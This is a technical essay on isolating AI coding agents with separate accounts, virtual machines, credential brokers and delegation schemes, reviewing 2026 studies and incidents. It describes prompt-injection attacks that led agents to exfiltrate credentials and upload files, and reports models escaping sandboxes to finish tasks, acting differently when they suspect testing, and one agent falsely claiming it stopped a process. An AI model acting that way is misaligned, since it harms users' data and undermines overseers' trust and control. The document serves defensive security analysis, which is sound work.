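- the safety of backups and upgrades between versions
- changes that Hazmat makes to file permissions at the start of a session
- the files that its privileged helper passes on
- the match between the policies of its native and Docker modes

Checks like these can find a sequence of steps that nobody thought to test, such as an interrupted removal that leaves the account in place without its firewall rules. But the model checker examines the specification, and Hazmat is a separate program written in Go, so the Go code could contain mistakes that the specification doesn't. Chen, Wagner and Dean avoided this problem in their study of user IDs by building their model from the observed behaviour of real kernels.

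The specifications also cannot show that Seatbelt enforces a profile correctly. Apple does not document the profile language, and Hazmat's developer treats Seatbelt as an extra layer, not as protection equal to that of a virtual machine.

### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Most of its users are not programmers, and Anthropic decided it could not expect them to judge shell commands, so it put the first version of Cowork in a virtual machine. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel, files and processes. The software that runs it is a hypervisor, the user's computer is the host, and the system inside the virtual machine is the guest.

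If Alice used this version of Cowork, the harness and all its commands would run as an ordinary Linux user in the guest. That user's ID has no meaning on her laptop. Cowork would give the guest access to the folder she selected and a folder of Claude's settings. Her SSH keys would have no path there. Her credentials would stay in her laptop's keychain, and the guest would get only a limited token for the session.

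Alice can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. An allowed folder may contain a link to a directory elsewhere, so Cowork must work out where a path leads before deciding whether to allow access.

This arrangement left no harness on the host that could run a command outside the limits, as Claude Code's harness can.

If the virtual machine failed to start, the harness inside it could not start either, and Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the harness to the host but kept running the agent's code in the virtual machine. Claude can now respond when the virtual machine fails to start and help the user fix the problem. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, because some of them need to communicate with programs there and companies found them hard to audit inside the virtual machine.

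Anthropic writes that moving the harness to the host had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still limits the agent's code. That is convincing for a hostile test script, which stays in the guest, but less so for the session as a whole. The harness now processes text from untrusted files on the host, where only the user's own permissions limit a local MCP server.

Developers can set up a similar division for coding agents. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes that run every command from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux environment. The environment contains only the folders the user allows and can reach only approved hosts. One prototype uses WebAssembly, another Apple's containers and the third the virtual machine software QEMU.

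### The three approaches on Alice's laptop

The table compares a same-user sandbox with its default settings, an account like the one agent-as-unix-user creates, and a virtual machine like Cowork's.

| | Same-user sandbox | Separate account | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege needed for setup | Usually none | An administrator, once | Often none, but an administrator may have to turn on virtualization |
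| Files the test script can read | Nearly everything Alice can read | The project and files open to all users, unless the setup grants more | The folders Alice has shared |
| Network control | A namespace or Seatbelt, with a proxy | Firewall rules for the account, which an administrator must add | Limits on the virtual machine's connection |
| Identity in the laptop's logs | Alice | The agent's account | The hypervisor, with details only inside the guest |
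| Cost | Milliseconds per command | Little computing time, but extra work on permissions and tools | Memory, disk space and time to start |
| If an attacker takes over the kernel | The attacker controls the laptop | The attacker controls the laptop | The attacker controls the guest and the shared folders |

The second row explains most of the appeal of a separate account. Alice's private files are closed to it by default instead of open, so a forgotten rule leaves them closed. This advantage is easily lost when the commands need her tools and settings, as Codex on Windows shows.

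A separate account also makes it easier to find out who did what. If Alice discovers a changed file on her laptop, the file's owner and the system's logs may show whether the agent's account was responsible. In a same-user sandbox, the agent runs as Alice, so both would show her account. If several agents share an account, the logs would not show which of them made the change.

Virtual machines make monitoring harder. Companies told Anthropic that the security software on their laptops could not monitor activity inside Cowork because the software detected only the hypervisor process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

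The main reason to accept these drawbacks is stronger protection against kernel flaws, as the last row of the table shows. A flaw in the laptop's kernel can defeat a same-user sandbox or a separate account, but an attacker in a virtual machine would also have to break through the hypervisor. This protection is still partial, and Anthropic writes that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent became root in the guest.

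Resource use can still rule out a virtual machine. In the bug report *Claude Desktop spawns 1.8 GB Hyper-V VM on every launch*, davidellett complained that Anthropic's desktop app started one even when the user only wanted to chat. OpenAI gives a different reason for not using virtual machines or containers in Codex. Many developers have built up a particular set of tools on their laptops over time, and recreating it elsewhere takes work.

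A separate account with a sandbox inside it is a reasonable choice for Alice if she has administrator rights and mostly runs packages she has some reason to trust. A virtual machine is better for code she thinks may be hostile, because she would not be relying on her laptop's kernel to contain it.

None of these approaches protects Alice from changes to the project itself, such as an altered build script. OpenAI gives an example that is harder to notice, in which a command alters the project's own copy of Prettier, a program that formats source code, in the `node_modules` directory. Git often ignores that directory, so Alice may not see the change when she reviews her files. If her editor runs Prettier whenever she saves, the altered copy runs outside the sandbox.

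## What tests and failures of 2026 showed

Alice's choice of protection depends on whether the limits hold while an agent is running and whether the agent uses authority it does not need. In 2026, researchers tested the protections of several agents, and Anthropic described some failures in its own products.

### Agents compared with operating systems

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, treated a coding agent as if it were an operating system and asked which of an operating system's parts it has. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks, such as file permissions and memory limits, and looked for the equivalent of each in five agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They used five verdicts:

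| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | The agent has the mechanism, and it works in essentially the same way | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
| Missing | The researchers found no equivalent | 65 |
| Mutated | The mechanism exists but behaves differently, so the usual reasoning about it does not apply | 14 |
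| Novel | The problem is specific to agents | 9 |

The nine novel mechanisms also carry one of the other verdicts, which is why the numbers add up to more than 116.

The researchers separated "isomorphic" from "degraded" using three criteria that James Anderson set out in 1972 for any mechanism that controls access. A program must not be able to bypass or tamper with the mechanism, and the mechanism must be simple enough for people to verify. A rule in the model's prompt fails all three, because the model may ignore it and injected text may override it.

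None of the eight mechanisms under identity and privilege carried over intact.

| Mechanism | What the researchers found in agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | The agent has no identity separate from the user's | Missing |
| Privilege levels | The user's requests, files and tool output all lead to actions with the same authority | Missing, novel |
| Kernel and user modes | Only a convention in the prompt separates them | Degraded |
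| Set-user-ID and other ways to gain privilege | Text that the model reads takes the place of a defined mechanism | Mutated |
| Access lists and capabilities | Permission modes and lists of allowed actions exist, but one approval tends to cover too much | Degraded |
| Protection of credentials | Every subprocess inherits them, and other processes with the same user ID can read them | Missing |
| Least privilege | The full set of tools is available by default | Missing |
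| Audit log | The agent writes its own record | Mutated |

Lacking many of these mechanisms is not a fault in itself. A Unix shell also has no user IDs or privilege levels of its own, because the kernel provides them. The gap matters more for an agent because a model may follow instructions in a file that a shell would only print. The first row has exceptions, such as Codex on Windows, which already runs commands under its own accounts.

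### Checks that cover only one tool

Li and colleagues then tested 25 of the 116 mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run used a fresh container without internet access, and all three harnesses used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, so the researchers could see what the harness would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others, the model made its own decisions, and the researchers repeated each case five times. They judged the results from the container's state, not from the agent's own report.

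The first experiment tested whether agents could write a harmless file outside the project. In "bypass" mode, which turns off permission prompts, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, while the file tools in Claude Code and Codex allowed it. A shell command could write the file in all three. When the real model controlled Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

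These runs show that a check inside one tool does not restrict the whole agent. They are not evidence that the model disobeyed its user, because the researchers had asked for the file. Codex did better in its default mode, where the kernel sandbox applies to the process and everything it starts.

The second experiment found a similar gap in controls on network access. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the host before contacting it, but a scripted shell command reached an internal test host under all three harnesses. With the real model, Codex's agent reached the host in all five runs, Gemini CLI's agent reached it in one, and Claude Code's agent never tried.

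A separate user ID would have closed the gap for files. The kernel checks the user ID of any process that tries to write to a file, so if the file tool and the shell both ran as "tester", neither could write to Alice's private directories. To close the gap for the network, an administrator would also have had to add a firewall rule for that account.

### What sub-agents inherit

A sub-agent is another run of the model that an agent starts to handle part of a task, such as searching a large project. Li and colleagues tested whether sub-agents have less authority than the parent agent that starts them. In all 45 runs, across all nine combinations of harness and permission mode, the sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could.

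A Unix child process also inherits its parent's authority at fork, but the parent can reduce that authority before exec. A harness could do the same for the commands that a sub-agent runs. If the sub-agent runs inside the harness's process, the kernel cannot assign them different user IDs, because they are a single process.

The same experiment tested whether an agent could stop a background task. Claude Code reported that it had stopped one, but the process was still running. Codex stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. If each task ran under its own account, an administrator could use that account's user ID to find and stop everything the task had started. Alice's harness would need a privileged helper to do this.

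### Credentials that the same user can read

In the thirteenth experiment, a process tried to read a secret from the environment variables of another process with the same user ID. It succeeded under all three harnesses, as expected from the Linux rules for processes that share a user ID.

The researchers also asked the real model to read such a secret, five times in each harness. The model revealed it in all five runs in Codex, four in Claude Code and none in Gemini CLI, where it masked the value in its answer. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's behaviour, because no harness prevented the reading. All three harnesses used the same model, so the instructions each one gave it may have affected what it did.

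This experiment gives the clearest support for running the commands under a different user ID from the harness that holds the secrets.

### The other experiments and their limits

The remaining nine experiments covered settings, records and other state that an agent relies on.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent's own settings | All three agents could change them in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI's also in its mode for edits |
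| Models that review actions | They blocked the action whenever the review failed, and approved 44 of 45 harmless actions |
| Saved notes | Later sessions loaded them as instructions, and copies remained after deletion |
| Resumed sessions | The permission mode did not carry over, but a scheduled task in Claude Code did |
| Simultaneous edits | Only Claude Code's own writing tool noticed that a file had changed since the agent read it |
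| Date and time | The model ignored a false date in a note in all 30 runs, but accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 |
| Session records | Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own in bypass mode, and all three loaded a forged record when they resumed a session |
| Downloaded content | It stayed in the session record after the task in all 15 runs |
| Reading untrusted files | Claude Code started a confined helper process for each file, and the researchers saw none for Gemini CLI |

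Running commands under a separate account would help protect the settings and session records in the table. These files normally belong to the user who runs the harness, so a test script running as tester could not change Alice's copies. The harness's own file tool still could, because it runs as Alice.

Most of the 116 verdicts have weaker support than these results. For 84 of them, Li and colleagues relied only on their own analysis of the agents' design and documentation. Of the 25 mechanisms they tested, 16 matched the analysis, 7 needed a more precise description, and 2 changed from "missing" to "degraded". They calculate that at least half of the 116 verdicts would still be "missing" if the untested ones changed at the same rate. However, they chose which mechanisms to test, so the rate may not apply to the rest.

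The experiments also covered only one model and one version of each product. Every run was "headless", with the task given on the command line and nobody supervising. The researchers calculated that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. They did not measure how often attacks succeed, so Alice cannot use their results to estimate how likely an attacker is to get her keys.

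### Four general-purpose assistants

Pirch and colleagues did carry out attacks, in a study from May 2026. They tested four assistants that people talk to through messaging apps and can extend with "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes programs:

- OpenClaw, the original, has the most features.
- IronClaw is a security-focused version that runs many of its tools in a restricted environment.
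- Nanobot has a core of less than 6,000 lines of code.
- NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, runs OpenClaw inside a container with extra controls.

The researchers installed each assistant in a virtual machine and restored it to the same state before every test. A monitor in the machine's kernel recorded the assistant's actions, so the researchers did not have to trust the assistant's own account. They tried each of sixteen attacks up to three times and counted it as successful if it worked once.

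| Type of protection | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the commands and code that run | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Separation between users, and between skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing of files, settings and credentials | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protection of logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
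| All successful attacks | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, because they lacked the features involved.

The third row is good evidence for sandboxing. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default and failed all five tests, including one in which the attacker asked for a secret in the user's home directory. The other three assistants, which had some form of sandbox, did not reveal the secret. A separate account would probably have protected it too, if other users could not read the file.

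All four assistants failed two of the tests. One person could obtain another person's data from the same assistant, and an attacker could make the assistant send messages to someone outside the conversation. Moving the whole assistant to its own account would not fix the first problem, because it would still run under one user ID for everyone it served. Android avoids this by giving each person's copy of an app a different ID. An assistant could similarly run a separate process with its own user ID for each person, as long as it also kept their conversations apart in the text it sent to the model.

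The results depend on the model more than the researchers' conclusion suggests. They used Qwen3.5, an open model, for the main tests and repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks on OpenClaw fell from sixteen to five. The researchers had not adapted these attacks to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker might do better. On IronClaw, six of the seven attacks still worked.

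### How often models use spare authority

In those tests, someone asked the agent to take the harmful action. Least privilege also matters if a model uses extra authority on its own initiative. Anthropic writes that its models have sometimes "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, using more than 1,800 scenarios. The figures below show the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

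| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Most of the scenarios could not be solved inside the sandbox, so a model that respected the limits had to leave the task unfinished. Alice's agent would face that choice much less often, so these figures are not estimates of how often it would misuse her keys. They do show that some models use access left available to them when it helps them finish, and that how often they do so can differ more than tenfold between versions.

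The low figure for Mythos 5.2 may not hold in real use, because a model might behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The result matters beyond the small group with access to Mythos because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with Fable available to everyone under stronger safeguards.

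An external tester saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its environment through a flaw in the sandbox, according to an Anthropic document on the model. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

If commands run under an account that cannot open Alice's credentials, an overeager model has less access beyond what its task needs. Training can also make the model overstep less often, but it does not stop a hostile test script.

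### Three failures at Anthropic

Anthropic has described several failures in its products, and three of them bear on whether a separate user ID would help.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code in which code ran before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code normally asks whether the user trusts a folder. In the simplest case, it read the project's settings before asking, and a hook in those settings could run immediately. A developer who opened someone else's repository to review it could therefore run that person's command. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before it reads or acts on such settings.

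Running only the agent's shell commands under another account would not have helped, because the harness started the hook itself. Running the whole harness as tester would have kept the hook away from Alice's SSH keys, but the hook could still have reached the project and any login details the harness kept in tester's home directory.

The second failure occurred in a February 2026 test, when a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The employee ran it. Along with routine steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out 24 times. The result covers a single prompt, so it doesn't measure how often phishing succeeds in general.

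Anthropic's filters check for actions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. The company concludes that only limits on file and network access would have worked. A separate user ID could have provided such a limit. If the agent's file tools and commands had run under an account without permission to read the credentials file, the kernel would have blocked access however convincing the prompt was. This would not have protected the credentials if the employee had given the agent a copy for its work.

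The third case involved Claude Cowork, which runs an agent's code in a virtual machine. The machine's proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's servers because Cowork needs them to work. A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions, and Claude followed them, uploading other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the connection's destination.

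A separate user ID would not have prevented this, because the agent's code already ran apart from the user's account and needed permission to read the folder to do its job. The proxy did not check the identity of the Anthropic account that would receive the files. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests with the session's own token. The company now regards each entry on a list of allowed domains as permission to use everything the domain offers, including uploads.

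Anthropic notes that established parts such as the hypervisor and seccomp held, while the proxy it had written itself failed. Other agents have had similar problems. InfoQ (2026) describes several flaws that let a sandboxed agent access files or settings that trusted programs outside the sandbox relied on.

### When the sandbox does not start

A sandbox can also fail to start, and the agent may then run without it. GitLab, which hosts code and runs automated jobs on it, lets customers run AI agents on "runners", the machines that carry out these jobs. According to *Remote execution environment sandbox*, GitLab confines the agents with Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which needs user and mount namespaces. Some runners do not allow jobs to create these namespaces, in which case the agent runs without a sandbox by default and GitLab puts a warning in the job's log.

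The rules about which websites the agent may contact also stop applying, so it can connect to anything the runner can reach. GitLab says this keeps jobs running while alerting users to the problem, but users can easily miss a warning in a job log, especially if the job succeeds. A launcher that ignores an error from setuid() creates the same kind of risk.

GitLab has a setting that makes the job fail instead. A group's owner or an administrator can turn it on, and individual projects cannot turn it off. Making the job fail follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, although customers have to turn the setting on.

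GitLab warns that even then the setting cannot guarantee isolation for every project. The setting checks that the job has a command with the sandbox runtime's name, but a project that supplies its own system image or setup script controls what that command does. GitLab also recommends restricting the job's network access from outside, such as with a firewall on the runner.

Like GitLab, the code editor Cursor can fall back to weaker protection, as users report in the forum thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*. Cursor then relies on a list of allowed commands and the user's approval, so some control remains.

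A separate account would not depend on namespaces. Its file permissions would still apply if the sandbox failed to start, as long as the launcher had switched to that account.

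## Which principal should an agent's subprocess act as?

A separate account keeps Alice's test script away from her private files, but some tests need access that only she has. For example, a test might download a package from her company's private registry, a server that holds the company's own packages. The registry requires a credential, which determines whether the request counts as Alice's, the agent's, or something in between. In 2025 and 2026, companies, researchers and standards bodies disagreed about which of these principals an agent's commands should act as.

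### What a user ID cannot express

Much of the difficulty comes from how little a user ID records. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) examine which parts of Linux and Windows could support agents. They write that identity on Linux describes users and processes but has no built-in way to represent a delegation for a specific goal. It also can't express limits on an action's arguments, and tracing an action through a chain of processes requires software to pass along extra identifiers. The table applies this to Alice's tests, which run as user 1001.

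| What Alice wants | What the user ID can express |
|---|---|
| To lend her registry access to this test run only | Nothing about purpose, because every process with ID 1001 has the same permissions |
| To allow downloading one package, but not publishing | Nothing, because the registry is another computer and never receives the user ID |
| To allow access for 20 minutes | No expiry, because a process keeps its ID until it changes it or ends |
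| A record that she asked an agent, which started a sub-agent, which ran the tests | At most the accounts in the real and effective IDs, without the steps between them |

The real and effective IDs come closest to recording a delegation, but the kernel normally checks only the effective ID, so it does not require both accounts to have permission.

Sharma and Shah would keep the agent's identity in a layer above the operating system. A person would delegate authority to the agent with a stated scope, purpose and expiry, and could revoke it at any time. The layer would start each command with few permissions and record both the agent and the person who delegated to it. The design is only a proposal, but it can use existing Linux features such as namespaces and seccomp.

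### Four positions

One position is that an agent extends its user, as a text editor does. The comparison fails because an agent, unlike an editor, may follow instructions in the files it opens. Alice's editor acts with her full authority, and few people would want a separate account for it. Running an agent this way also has practical advantages, since it needs no setup, lets the agent do whatever she asks, and leaves no doubt about who started it.

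Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues against letting an agent borrow a person's login, because the agent then inherits everything the person can reach and nobody can tell its actions from the person's (interview in Help Net Security, *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, raises the same objections. Borrowed identities are still common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as principals of their own and another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings that services use to recognize a caller.

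Under the second position, the agent is its own principal. Thakker recommends this for an agent that does a job for a business, such as one that sorts support tickets from every customer and belongs to no single employee. The company can limit the agent to reading the queue and changing labels, and can revoke its access without locking anyone out.

A general-purpose agent is harder to fit into a single account. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that an account with enough permissions for all of an agent's tasks will often have too many for any one of them. If an agent serves several people, someone with little access may also get the agent to use its own access on their behalf. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes this risk for customer service agents.

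A third position combines the two identities. When an agent works for one person, Thakker wants each request to carry both identities and the system to allow only what both may do. Suppose Alice can download and publish her team's packages, and the agent can download every team's packages but publish none. A request carrying both identities can then only download her team's packages, so neither gains the other's extra permissions. Codex's write-restricted tokens on Windows already apply this kind of double check to local files. The shared permissions may still be much broader than the task requires. Alice's tests need one package, but she and the agent may both have access to hundreds.

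The fourth position ties authority to the task, using capabilities much as Hardy proposed. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an operating system in which an agent first submits a manifest listing the data, network addresses and tools the task requires. The system then creates an environment with access only to those. The account matters less here because a process without a capability for publishing cannot publish, whoever started it.

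However, the manifest has to be correct. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that no system can determine the intent of arbitrary code, so an agent might declare "data analysis" and run something else. They also write that limiting what an agent can do does not settle who is responsible for it. They require a person to confirm actions such as transferring money.

Anthropic asks whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend. That seems right, partly because names help with logs, revocation and responsibility, while capabilities limit what a command can do. A test run can have both a capability for one package and a log entry that names Alice and her agent.

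### Prompt injection as a confused-deputy attack

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation by an agent as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. By this definition, an agent can escalate its privilege without breaking any permission rule. If injected text leads Alice's agent to publish a package when she asked only for tests, the registry accepts the upload because the token is valid.

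In one of their examples, a third-party web-browsing agent in a smart home has hidden instructions in its prompt. It cannot unlock the front door, but it can message a second agent that controls the lock. The second agent trusts the message and opens the door, which makes it a confused deputy.

Hardy's compiler held authority from two sources and used the wrong one. A coding agent may hold only Alice's authority but mistake whose instructions it is following. Capabilities are therefore a weaker remedy for the agent than for the compiler, whose programmers could fix in advance which capability it used for each file. The agent's model chooses each time, and injected text can lead it to use a legitimate capability for the wrong purpose, so it is safer to withhold the capability to publish before the model reads any untrusted text.

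### Session tokens and delegation

A service on another computer needs something to check in place of a user ID, usually a token. In Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, the session token can be revoked separately from the user's own, so if a session goes wrong, its access can end while the user stays logged in.

On-behalf-of delegation adds the agent's name. In Alice's case, it would work roughly like this:

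1. Alice logs in to her company's authorization server and agrees to let the agent download packages.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the same server.
3. The server issues a short-lived token that names Alice, names the agent as the one acting for her, and lists what it may do.
4. The registry checks the token and records both names.

The scheme becomes difficult when the agent starts a sub-agent. Each step in the chain should narrow the permissions, so that a sub-agent never has more than Alice approved. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth 2.0, the most widely used standard for delegated access, handles one step well but doesn't support longer chains. On a single machine, a harness can narrow a child's permissions between fork and exec, but there is no common method for narrowing them across several companies' services.

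Short-lived tokens can also expire before a long task finishes. The usual solution is a second token, called a refresh token, that obtains new ones. Thakker warns that a refresh token stored beside the agent is itself a long-lived secret. He suggests tying tokens to the machine or container that requested them, so that a stolen copy does not work elsewhere.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker keeps the real secret out of the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares this with two alternatives. An ordinary API token is simple, but code in the sandbox can leak it. A token that proves the sandbox's identity can be exchanged for temporary access, but many services do not accept one. Cloudflare prefers a proxy that adds the secret to outgoing requests, but it was also announcing that proxy as a product.

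Nono, an open-source sandbox based on Landlock and Seatbelt, has such a broker. nolabs-ai's *nono*, the project's own page, gives the example of an agent that uses `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool:

1. The agent asks to run `gh issue list`.
2. The broker checks the command's arguments against a policy. In the example, the policy allows only listing and viewing issues.
3. It starts `gh` in a separate sandbox with its own rules for files and the network. The tool does not inherit the agent's wider access.
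4. `gh` receives a "phantom" token, a random string that GitHub would not accept.
5. `gh` sends its request through a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the phantom and the request, which must be a read of one repository's issues.
6. The proxy replaces the phantom with the real token and forwards the request.

A demonstration in the documentation for Kubernetes, which runs containers on many machines, uses the same exchange and makes each phantom valid for only one session. Nono can also limit access to a single tool call, according to Help Net Security's *Nono*. The arrangement can therefore express most of what Alice's user ID could not, including a purpose, limits on arguments and an expiry, while the process keeps the same user ID throughout.

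Nono can instead place a real GitHub token in the sandbox. VSHN's *Sandboxing AI Sessions* explains how to do this with a token that can only read selected repositories. This is easier to set up, but code in the sandbox can copy the token, which also works outside the sandbox.

For some services, a broker has to do more than replace a string. Requests to Amazon's cloud carry a signature computed with the secret key, so the broker has to produce a new signature. The broker in NVIDIA's *AWS SigV4 Credential Signing* removes the placeholder signature and signs the request again with the real key.

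Strands Box, from AWS, goes further by considering what the agent has already done. Shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic pass through four checkpoints that share one history (Help Net Security, *Strands Box*). A rule can block web requests after the agent has read customer data, for example, or allow `git push` only after the tests have passed. The sandbox makes these checkpoints the only way out. AWS engineer Brooker (2026) had argued in January for this arrangement, with a single gateway that the agent cannot bypass because its packets can go nowhere else.

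Strands Box adds code that must be trusted. Brooker acknowledges that a bug in its interpreters or protocol handlers could let an agent bypass the policy. Files that the user opens to the agent directly also skip the checkpoints, so the history doesn't record when the agent reads them. Strands Box is a developer preview for Macs with Apple silicon.

### Alice's registry token

Suppose Alice's own token lets her download and publish all her team's packages, but her tests need only one, `billing-utils`. The test script contains hostile code. The table shows what happens to the secret under each position.

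| Position | What the script can reach | What hostile code can do with it | Name in the registry's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent extends Alice | Her own token, in `~/.npmrc` or the environment | Copy it, and later download or publish any of her team's packages | Alice |
| The agent is its own principal | A read-only token that belongs to the agent | Copy it, and download everything the agent can, perhaps including packages closed to Alice | The agent |
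| Both identities travel | A short-lived token that names both | Copy it, and download whatever both may read until it expires | Alice and the agent |
| Authority attaches to the task | A placeholder from a broker | Download `billing-utils` while the tests run | Depends on the credential the broker uses |

Under the first position, Alice's company also has to revoke her own token after a leak, which interrupts her work. Removing the token from the environment helps only if no file contains it. Commands can pick up secrets that the agent itself never reads, so Apache Magpie uses both a wrapper that strips credentials from the environment and a sandbox that blocks access to files.

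The last row assumes a carefully limited broker. Suppose instead that the broker holds Alice's own token and adds it to every request addressed to the registry. The script has no right to publish, but when it sends a request to publish an altered `billing-utils`, the registry accepts the package because the request carries Alice's token. Alice's colleagues then install the attacker's code. The broker has become a confused deputy, and hiding the token from the script did not prevent the attack.

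Two changes prevent this. The broker can refuse everything except downloads of the named package, and the company can give the broker a read-only token, so that a gap in its rules would not allow writes. If several sandboxes share a broker, it must also tell them apart, or one project's tests could use another's access. Cloudflare's proxy can choose a different secret for each sandbox.

Thakker observes that putting a secret in a vault on the same host as the agent only moves it. Likewise, a broker running as user 1000 on Alice's laptop would be exposed to any unsandboxed script with the same ID. The broker needs a different user ID from the script, or the script needs a sandbox that hides the broker.

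Even a permitted download can leak data, because the script can put a secret in the web address it requests. With a private registry, the secret reaches only the company's server, and an attacker would need access to that server's logs to read it. Public registries are riskier because strangers can publish there. Thakker therefore recommends that agents install packages only from an internal registry, which also lets the company hold back new releases until someone has reviewed them.

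### A framework with test results

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues built and tested SEAgent, a mandatory access control system, which means that the agent cannot change or override its rules. SEAgent labels each agent, tool and database by how trustworthy it is and how sensitive its actions are. It records how information flows between them and blocks forbidden paths. For example, one rule stops an unverified agent from triggering a sensitive tool, even through other agents. In the smart home, this rule prevents the browsing agent from unlocking the door.

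The researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with prompt injections. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. IsolateGPT is an earlier defence that runs each tool separately.

| Tasks | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 51.39% | 2.08% | 0% |
| Slack | 84.13% | 0% | 0% |
| Travel | 10.42% | 1.67% | 0% |
| Office work | 26.46% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |

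On harmless tasks from another benchmark, SEAgent raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools and wrongly flagged 5.13% of those with three or more. The two false alarms occurred because the researchers had labelled Wikipedia untrustworthy. With its memory component on, SEAgent made the correct tool calls 68.29% of the time, compared with 72.97% for an unprotected agent. Tasks with one tool took 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83, though the policy checks took only a few milliseconds in separate tests.

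The zeros depend on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. The attack on the door lock was a single case study, because the researchers found no large benchmark for attacks between agents. SEAgent also assumes the tools are trustworthy. It could stop injected text from leading Alice's agent to call a sensitive tool, but could not limit what her test script does once it is running.

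### Two designs on paper

Parkinson and colleagues, in October 2026, proposed elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with little authority and borrows more. It works as follows:

1. The agent has a small baseline of permissions, and its owner sets the most it may ever request.
2. Before it acts, it is shown what each extra permission would cost.
3. A separate program, the issuer, checks each request against a list of forbidden combinations and then against a budget that refills over time.
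4. The issuer lends the permission for a fixed period. The permission ends early if the agent gives it back or the budget runs out.
5. If a request is within the owner's limits but the agent cannot afford it, the owner decides.

The cost per minute is *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …), with one term for each borrowed permission. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination of permissions. The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. A session with one of the three has *s* = 1.5, a session with two has *s* = 3, and the issuer always refuses the third. A returned permission still counts toward the three, because the model may remember what it read.

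In a worked example, an agent has to repair a build after reading public comments, which are untrusted input. Reading the code uses 1.5 units per minute. Reading and writing it uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, because writing to a public repository can also send data out. If the agent reads first and requests write access only after finding the fault, it uses 93 units and holds write access for 6 minutes. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240 units.

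In a second example, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories before it runs short of budget, but the issuer refuses to let it publish throughout. The rule forbidding the combination prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much the agent can read. A budget alone would be poor protection because a leak can take seconds.

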